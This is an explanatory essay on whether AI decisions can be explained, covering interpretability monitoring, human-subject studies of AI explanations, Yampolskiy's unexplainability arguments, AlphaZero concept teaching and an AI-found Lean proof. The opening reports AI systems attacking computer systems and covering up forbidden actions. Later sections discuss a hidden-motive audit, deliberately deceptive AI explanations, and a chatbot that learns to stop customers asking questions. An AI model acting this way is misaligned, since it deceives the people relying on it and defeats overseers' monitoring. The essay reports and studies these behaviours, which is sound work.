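For years Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 the team's Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

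One reason is urgency. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their chains of thought may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to know why. The other reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while turning activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to base monitoring tools on it. The team doesn't yet consider those tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

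Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nick Cammarata disagrees that the larger goal is out of reach, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most of the neurons, or basic units, in even the largest language models. Many researchers had thought that networks jumble unrelated concepts together in each neuron. Cammarata attributes the jumbling to the design of the early networks they studied. In one image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense, but at least 99% did after ordinary improvements to the design.

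Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it's right, knowing what each neuron responds to only begins to explain a decision that depends on a great many neurons. For now, the developers with the best access to their own models can explain particular episodes, with effort, but can't fully explain how the models work.

### Who gets to look

All of these methods need the activations, which only someone running the model can record. A bank that rents Claude over the internet only sends and receives text. Anthropic has published its training code, ready-made autoencoders for several models whose weights anyone can download, and a public demonstration. It hasn't done the same for Claude. People from several universities and institutes took part in the research on activation oracles, but only Anthropic staff ran the experiments on a Claude model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of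 Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) likewise complains that outsiders have no idea whether techniques for studying individual neurons work on the big companies' unpublished designs.

A bank with an open model is better off, though the tool takes a lot of computing power. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The verbalizer then writes about 500 fragments of text for each activation. Describing a whole 2,000-fragment loan application at one layer would take about a million fragments, so the bank would have to choose which parts to read.

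The bank would probably also retrain the model on its own past loans. A verbalizer learns to read one specific model, but the bank may not have to train a new one from scratch. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder still worked on lightly retrained copies of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest one.

The applicant can't do any of this even if the original model is free to download, because the retrained copy is on the bank's computers. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such models secret. At best, she would get a description that somebody else had produced and selected. Šekrst and Geld fear that regulators who have read about machines' "true thoughts" will treat such a description as testimony, or take the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

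That second mistake would be easy to make. In Anthropic's hidden-motive test, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through listed some of the odd habits the motive produced, but not the motive. Someone who received only the second set could not have known what was missing. An outside auditor would therefore need to choose the layer and the passages to examine. A company could allow this on its own premises without handing over the model.

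## Whether people understand the explanations they are given

An auditor could confirm that the bank's explanation is true, and the applicant might still not understand it. Asking her won't settle the question, because people often overestimate their own understanding. It is better to look at what she can do once she has read the explanation:

- predict the system, for example by working out whether it would approve her on £52,000
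- spot its errors, such as a missed payment that belongs to somebody else
- contest the decision, by telling a human reviewer what is wrong with it
- change the outcome next time, perhaps by waiting two years before she reapplies

A person can have one of these abilities without another. If the bank writes "We refused you because of the payment you missed in March", she can see at once whether the entry is wrong. But she can't tell that the bank will ignore the missed payment once she has lived at her address for five years. She could work that out from the full formula if she is comfortable with the arithmetic.

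### The feeling of understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found it in experts and children.

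One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker. They want instructions, and a lecture on radio waves would annoy them. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily confuse the two as well. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they can easily look up, and predicts that AI will make the illusion worse.

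A bank that wants to know whether its explanations work could use Rozenblit and Keil's method and ask customers to say, in their own words, what would have changed the decision. It should not ask them whether the explanations were clear.

### A formula in plain sight

Our bank's formula has only three inputs, so publishing it seems an obvious way to help people check it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Like the bank's formula, the model multiplied facts about each flat by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw the multipliers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two inputs, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight.

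In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, while those who could see the eight-input formula did worse than even people who saw no formula.

Seeing the model's formula made people worse at correcting a serious mistake it made. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

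The formula may have distracted people from the flat itself. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake better than earlier participants had. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for participants who read a note pointing out the flat's odd layout.

A loan officer with the bank's formula on her screen could have the same trouble. She might check that 40 + 18 − 12 + 6 makes 52 and fail to notice that the missed payment is older than the applicant's account. A note pointing out the date would help her more than the multipliers do.

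### Agreeing with the machine

Explanations might still help people who make decisions together with an AI. Many early studies found that they did, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation they don't understand.

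Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions like those on American law school admission tests. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, which is not a meaningful difference.

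That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. This can happen when an explanation makes a wrong answer sound reasonable. No software could produce good enough explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including reasonable-sounding arguments for the AI's wrong answers. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

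On the logic questions, 63% of participants who saw one version of the explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People helped by an AI did much better than people working alone, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

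The experiments may have given people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went along. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people had both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the data are so sparse that the true figure could be below zero. None of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so some other difference between them could be responsible.

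If feedback makes explanations useful, loan officers are much better placed than applicants to benefit from them. An officer handles hundreds of cases and eventually learns which of the borrowers she approved have repaid. An applicant gets a single explanation of a refusal and may never find out whether it was correct.

### Longer answers and greater confidence

Chatbots usually explain themselves in paragraphs, and people respond to the length of the text as well as its content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The questions were hard for anyone without specialist knowledge, so participants had to judge mainly from the model's explanations.

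The models had useful information about whether their answers were right that didn't reach the readers. A model computes a probability for its answer. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher probability about 75–78% of the time. Readers' ratings favoured the right answer only 59–60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. A bare statement that the model was "somewhat sure" of its answer was about as useful for telling right answers from wrong ones as a long explanation.

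Hong and Roth found something similar when they asked volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations barely improved the volunteers' predictions but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model also applied to the next question, but misled people when they included a detail that only sounded relevant. In one case, the model had compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

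Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Some answers were wrong, and some came with explanations. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People who saw an explanation also rated the answer as easier to act on and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Researchers therefore shouldn't measure actionability, the quality Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to have, by asking people to rate it.

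Theta's explanations justified its answers but did not describe how it had reached them. "You missed a payment in March" can both justify a refusal and describe what caused it, so an applicant who accepts it as the cause may also accept that the refusal was fair.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that required them to judge how much trust something deserved, and a language model's explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This is weak evidence because there were so few volunteers. It also has the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified, since people could have improved by copying the model if it was usually right.

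### Good reasons for false claims

The experiments described so far tested honest attempts at helpful explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberately misleading ones. Participants rated how true a news headline seemed, from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason.

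One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and contraception, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation hadn't said anything about such an event. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true, and it described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in several cities. Such detail makes a claim sound researched, but a bus tour with a different name wouldn't make the headline true.

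The published results (Danry, 2025) cover the 589 people who rated headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected.

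People were less easily persuaded when the reason didn't logically support the verdict, which suggests that they read the explanations with some attention. But a false premise can logically support a false conclusion. "You missed a payment in March" would be a logical reason to refuse a loan even if the applicant had paid on time, and she could recognize the error only because she knows her own history. If the bank told her instead that people with her spending pattern often default, she would have nothing to check it against.

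Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and selected its best explanations for the experiment. Newer models write more fluently, so a bank or a propagandist using one would need to do much less selecting.

### Losing a case and not appealing

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with an AI's assistance. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports that confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, on a seven-point scale.

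Explanations also made people less inclined to appeal. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 after the general explanation of the AI and 4.33 after the explanation of the recommendation.

The researchers see this as good news for courts. Explanations made people feel the process was fair, and feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is worth having even for someone who loses their case. But the experiment doesn't show that the trust was deserved, because participants only imagined the case and the results don't distinguish correct rulings from mistaken ones.

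Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without explanations, half of the 100 and half of the other 900 would appeal, so a higher court would hear 50 of the wrongly decided cases. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, it would hear only 40, and ten more people would be left with a wrong ruling. Good explanations would make the 100 more likely to appeal and the other 900 less likely.

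A general explanation of how an AI works discouraged appeals nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation, although it gave people almost nothing to check in their own case. This is a reason to doubt that people were using the explanations to judge the ruling. It also suggests that a court could reduce appeals by sending everyone the same general explanation.

Researchers could test whether explanations help people judge rulings by planting errors in some of the rulings. They would give half the participants a sound ruling and half a ruling that relied on, say, somebody else's criminal record, then compare how many in each half wanted to appeal with and without an explanation. If the explanation lowered both numbers by the same amount, it would have made people more trusting but no better at judging the ruling.

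### What helps people notice a mistake

Several of these experiments did find ways to reduce misplaced trust. When Kim and colleagues added links to sources, people relied less on Theta's wrong answers and more on its right ones. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

The bank could provide something like a source by printing the entry behind its reason, with the date and amount of the missed payment and the name of the company that reported it. An applicant who sees a gas bill for a flat she has never lived in will know the entry is wrong without understanding the model. Contradictions are harder to use, because a company is unlikely to leave them in its explanations on purpose. But an applicant with access to a chatbot could ask for the reason twice, in different words, and compare the answers.

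Accurate expressions of doubt help too. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. They then kept only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability. In these responses, people's confidence tracked the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this from existing data, so it would be worth testing with people who receive only matched wording.

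Showing a model's confidence can also backfire. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a language model's answers raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but doubled their overconfidence, the amount by which their confidence exceeded their accuracy. When people also saw how confident the model was, their overconfidence nearly tripled. The two results are compatible if the effect of showing confidence depends on whether that confidence is accurate. As the paper's title indicates, the models were overconfident, and this seems to have made people more overconfident too.

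In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants tell when to doubt the model, but it didn't help them choose better answers themselves. Doubt may be enough for a borrower who has been refused a loan, because she can ask a human to review her file without working out the correct score.

Another approach is to ask people questions instead of giving them answers. Danry describes an earlier experiment in which an AI turned the information behind its verdict into questions for people to think through. They became better at recognising flawed arguments than people who had received ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. A loan officer's software could ask "Does this missed payment belong to this applicant?" before it displays a score. Like the third experiment with the flats, this would make her look at the case before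 the score could influence her.

### Experts, beginners and everyone else

Experts may not use explanations any better than other people do. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated from images how far along pregnancies were. After seeing a model's estimates, they moved their own roughly two-thirds of the way towards them. Adding explanations did not significantly change how closely they followed the model, although their confidence rose slightly, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Vaccaro and colleagues, whose studies included doctors, students and people recruited online, found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

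People who build AI systems can be misled as well. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used two popular explanation tools to examine a model that predicted incomes. The tools' charts helped some find gaps in the data, but many misread the charts or trusted them too much, even when the researchers had altered the output so that the explanations made no sense. In a follow-up survey of about 200 specialists, many admitted that they didn't understand the mathematics behind the charts but were still willing to use them to decide whether a model was ready for the public.

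Experts' main advantage may be that they know enough about the subject to recognise a wrong answer. People who know little about it have more reason to defer. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* found that seeing a model's answer increased people's overconfidence most on the questions where they had been least sure. On those questions, seeing the answer nearly tripled their overconfidence, and seeing the model's confidence as well more than quadrupled it. An applicant who has never read a credit file is similarly unsure, unlike the officer who refused her.

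MIT Technology Review also reports a study by the computer scientist Iris Howley and colleagues, in which people's ability to understand a visualisation depended on their level of education.

If AI must explain itself to everyone, that includes people who rarely take part in such experiments. All of Steyvers and colleagues' participants were native English speakers, with a median age of 34, and everyone in Danry's study was fluent in English. Bansal and colleagues used a screening test, and only 35% of the people they recruited for the logic questions passed it and finished the task. Screening makes sense in an experiment that needs people who can do the task, but a bank would have to explain its decision to every customer it refuses. The results may therefore overstate how well explanations work for people who read slowly or in a second language.

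The format of an explanation can also exclude people. For the book reviews, Bansal and colleagues' software highlighted a sentence in the same colour as the button for the AI's answer. A blind person would need the software to say aloud which sentence was highlighted, and someone who can't distinguish the colours would need a label. These changes are easy, but somebody has to think of them. An older customer who doesn't use the internet may need a letter or a phone call, even if the company has a good chatbot.

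### Explanations made to measure

Advocates of a duty to explain can reply that one explanation doesn't have to suit everyone. Upol Ehsan, who studies how people interact with AI, told MIT Technology Review that an AI that diagnoses cancer should explain itself very differently to an oncologist and to the patient. Chatbots make this easy. One could explain a loan refusal to the loan officer in a table, to the applicant in three plain sentences, and to her father in Polish, and any of them could ask it what a word means.

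Letting people ask an AI to adapt its explanations is a good answer to the problems of language and format, but a weaker one to the problem of misplaced trust. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied conversations in which a language model gave people explanations. Among people who showed a lot of insight as they talked, those who more often expressed confusion or asked for help gained more confidence, while among people who showed little insight, those who did so more often gained less. So the people who most need an adaptable explanation may benefit least from being able to ask for one. This finding is a correlation, and it concerns confidence, which the other experiments show is a poor guide to understanding.

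The goal the system adapts towards also matters. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots give long explanations partly because people prefer long answers and developers train the models on those preferences. A chatbot that learned from each customer's reactions could become very good at finding the explanation that stops her asking questions, even if she still doesn't understand. The bank might see that as success, because it would rather not deal with a complaint.

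The chatbot could adapt to her understanding instead if it tested her. After explaining the refusal, it might ask whether she thinks she would be approved with the same income and one more year at her address. If she says yes, it can show her that she would score 54 and explain the five-year rule in another way. The bank would get the right answers from the formula or, if it uses a language model, by rerunning the application with the changed details, because a model's own account of its decisions is sometimes highly misleading. The bank would also have to keep a copy of each conversation, because 10,000 tailored explanations could each contain a different mistake, whereas an auditor can check a single leaflet given to 10,000 customers.

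## Whether some AI decisions are beyond human understanding

Clearer wording, a source to check or a patient chatbot would have helped many of the people in those experiments. But Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no one could understand some decisions by advanced AI, however intelligent they were and however well the decisions were explained. If he is right, a duty to explain every decision to everyone would sometimes be impossible to meet.

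He makes two claims. The first, which he calls unexplainability, is that for certain decisions nobody can give an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The second, incomprehensibility, is that no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He is mainly thinking of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, acting in new and unrestricted situations. He accepts that people can explain and understand a program that plays noughts and crosses.

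Read strictly, the two claims are almost the same. If every accurate explanation of a decision is too hard for any human to understand, then no explanation is both accurate and comprehensible, and the reverse also holds. But he gives a different reason for each, arguing for the first that a decision can contain too much information to fit into a useful explanation, and for the second that human minds are too limited to understand the explanation.

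### Squeezing a decision into fewer words

Yampolskiy reasons that a useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. He compares this to lossless compression, which shrinks a computer file in a way that lets the original be restored exactly. Mathematicians have proved that no method can shorten every file.

The proof only involves counting. There are eight strings of three bits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. If each of the eight were given a shorter code, at least two would have to share one, and nobody could tell from the code which string it stood for.

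Few strings of bits can be shortened by much. Fewer than one in 512 strings of 1,000 bits can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹¹ codes of 990 bits or less. A whole number can encode any decision, together with the data and model behind it, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than that number.

The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look like the results of coin tosses, and a trained network is not a random string. Suppose a lender records a hundred yes-or-no facts about each applicant, which allows for 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different applicants. If the lender tossed a coin for each of them, the list of results would almost certainly have no short description. A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up only 16 billion bits, yet it gives an answer for all 10³⁰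 applicants. It can only do this by following some sort of pattern, which an explanation can describe.

Nobody can read 16 billion bits either. Counting strings can't show how much further a person could shorten them and still tell the applicant something true, because that depends on the network.

An explanation can also be accurate without being complete. When a lender names two facts out of a hundred, Yampolskiy calls the explanation inaccurate because the other 98 contributed too. But if the network refuses everyone who is bankrupt, whatever their other 99 answers, the lender can tell a bankrupt applicant so in one sentence. That explanation is entirely true, although it doesn't cover how the network treats anyone else.

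Some refusals have no such short guarantee. If a network weighs a hundred facts finely against each other, it might take 60 of them to guarantee a refusal. An engineer could find out whether a particular refusal depends on one fact or 60, and the lender could then decide whether to use a model that produces many refusals that depend on 60. Yampolskiy thinks an AI that kept to decisions it could explain would make worse ones, which would be a drawback of requiring explanations.

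### Finite minds and clever ones

To support his second claim, Yampolskiy points out that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, while there is no limit to how many states a mind could have. Some possible minds therefore have far more states than ours, and he concludes that we could never fully understand them.

An AI with more possible states than a human brain would be beyond full human understanding if understanding something required a separate mental state for each of its states. A pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers can be given 10¹⁶ different sums, which would take a person more than 300 million years to work through at one per second. But a child who has learned to carry the 1 understands how to do all of them. If "fully understand" means keeping track of every possible state, nobody fully understands a laptop, or another person, whose brain has about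 as many states as their own.

Yampolskiy's argument from intelligence is harder to dismiss, since everybody has met an explanation they couldn't follow. Universities set entrance exams because some subjects demand more ability than others. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed and an egg, or a stork, and leave out DNA. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as wide. He predicts that people won't be able to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. He thinks the real limit may be much lower, because people can hold only about seven things in short-term memory.

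The figure of 250 adds little. It would be ten standard deviations above the average, but an IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure how hard an idea is to understand. People also get around their poor memories by writing things down and dividing work among specialists. In the example of the child, the simplified answer partly succeeds, because a child who hears about the seed and the egg has learned something true, unlike one who hears about the stork. We should worry that neither child can tell which sort of answer she got.

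The comparison with children favours Yampolskiy in one respect. A five-year-old will eventually be able to study biology, but an adult won't develop the abilities of a superintelligence. Researchers would need to test whether adults can still learn from one rather than deduce the answer from an IQ scale.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, he argues, some decisions have no explanation. He admits that this correspondence need not preserve what the decisions are about, and the argument fails for that reason. The bank's model reached its decision about our applicant through a finite calculation. Anyone with the weights and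 her application can prove that it outputs "refuse" by running it again, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out. There might be no proof that refusing her was the best decision, but such a proof would justify the decision rather than explain it, and human bankers don't prove that their decisions are best either.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that human explanations also fail his standard. People can't say how they recognise a face or what attracts them to a particular person. He regards people as black boxes too, and thinks this supports his view that every sufficiently complex intelligence makes decisions it can't explain.

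He is consistent, but his standard gives little reason to worry about AI in particular. By that standard, no doctor has ever explained a diagnosis, yet patients can tell a helpful explanation from an evasive one. The law doesn't demand complete detail either, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sending a complex formula isn't enough to explain a decision.

Yampolskiy's conclusion also goes further than his arguments. He sets out to show that "certain decisions" cannot be explained, but concludes that no non-trivial explanation can be both accurate and understandable. MYCIN's rules had other shortcomings, but they were both accurate and understandable.

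Despite these arguments, when a machine is much better than humans at something, people may in practice be able to learn only part of what it knows, after a lot of work and perhaps only if they are already experts. Chess is a good test of this because machines overtook people long ago and the quality of a move is fairly easy to check.

### Four grandmasters at school

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, taught itself by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined its network and found many strong correspondences between its activations and the concepts that human players use, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

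Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. They had some reason to think such concepts exist, because in 2016 a related program, AlphaGo, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished him and the commentators and that players still discuss.

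Their search went as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Whatever the stronger version knew about these positions, it had probably learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. They looked for a list of weights that gave the preferred sequence the higher score at every step, where the score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. They favoured lists made up mostly of zeros. Such a list is what they call a concept.
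3. They found other positions in which the same list separated the good sequence from the bad ones. These became puzzles that illustrate the concept.
4. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the right move in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest, to see whether the concept was teachable.
5. They dropped any concept that they could reconstruct as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's own, because people might already know it.

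The fourth step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts, and the fifth eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 in every 1,000.

Four of the world's best players then tried to learn some of these concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

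| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to an obvious square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the obvious square. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king exposed, so several moves later White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" but had missed it, and had also failed to solve the other three puzzles for that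 concept. After studying the solutions, the grandmaster solved two out of four new ones.

Players sometimes failed to learn. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues describe a concept that involves gaining space on the board instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. One grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the lesson but missed one afterwards, rejecting AlphaZero's pawn move because Black could reply with a rook. AlphaZero's analysis had included that reply and rated the rook as badly placed. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

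Four people are too few to prove much, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The lesson may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves without teaching them any particular concept, though Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games would help to settle the question. The researchers made that comparison only with their AI pupil, which learned much less from the ordinary positions than from the concept puzzles.

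With those reservations, the experiment is evidence against the idea that no human can understand how a much stronger AI plays. Top players seem to have learned some of the concepts it uses. How much remains out of reach is unclear, because the researchers removed the concepts that were hard to teach before showing the rest to anyone. The 97.6% figure doesn't measure what people can't learn either, since many of the discarded concepts may have been useless or have applied to only one position.

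Schut and colleagues find it hard to name the concepts the grandmasters learned without oversimplifying, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture them fully. The grandmasters learned these concepts without explanation, by watching good play and imitating it, as an apprentice does. A loan officer might pick up an unnamed pattern in the bank's model the same way, but our applicant has only her own case to learn from. The grandmasters are also in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, so their results are a poor guide to what AI could teach everyone.

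### Seventeen million lines

Mathematics allows a stricter test of whether people can understand AI decisions. Yampolskiy considers the ideal explanation of a decision to be a proof that it was correct, and AI systems produced several important proofs in 2026. A correct proof is completely accurate, so the only question is whether anyone can understand it.

The most famous unsolved problem in mathematics is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function called zeta. For a number s greater than 1, zeta is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on, and mathematicians have extended it to other numbers, including complex ones. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only where s has a real part of ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, it puts tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

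Lay readers can get a good idea of what the Riemann hypothesis means, though understanding why it is true is much harder. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) is an interactive website that Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 wrote at the request of Casey Dunn at Yale. It starts with a sum the reader could do by hand and works up from there.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge published no readable version. He first said one would run to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't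 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. At a hundred pages a day, much faster than anyone reads mathematics, it would take about 20 months to read.

Mathematicians were nevertheless sure within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish. The statement in the code had to be the real Riemann hypothesis, the code had to run without errors, it had to prove that statement and not a similar one, and the proof had to be valid. They tested the proof's validity with several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, so that a mistake in one was unlikely to appear in the others. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also ran his own checks,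 described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He used an independent checker to go through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and found no errors.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. A person has to read the statement being proved carefully and trust the checkers, which are small enough for experts to inspect, but the computer can check the 17 million lines. As Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks therefore don't explain the proof.

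Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. An AI's output that looks impossibly long may therefore be much longer than necessary. They also posted an edition for human readers, which has 300,000 lines. It is about four times as long as the compact version, which is evidence against the idea that explaining something means compressing it. The extra length is there because people need intermediate steps and reminders that a computer doesn't need.

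Mathematicians have also begun to write ordinary accounts. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three sentences. The proof first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. Standard methods then use this limit to show that the zeta function has no zeros on one side of the critical line, and a known symmetry of the function rules out zeros on the other. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the first step.

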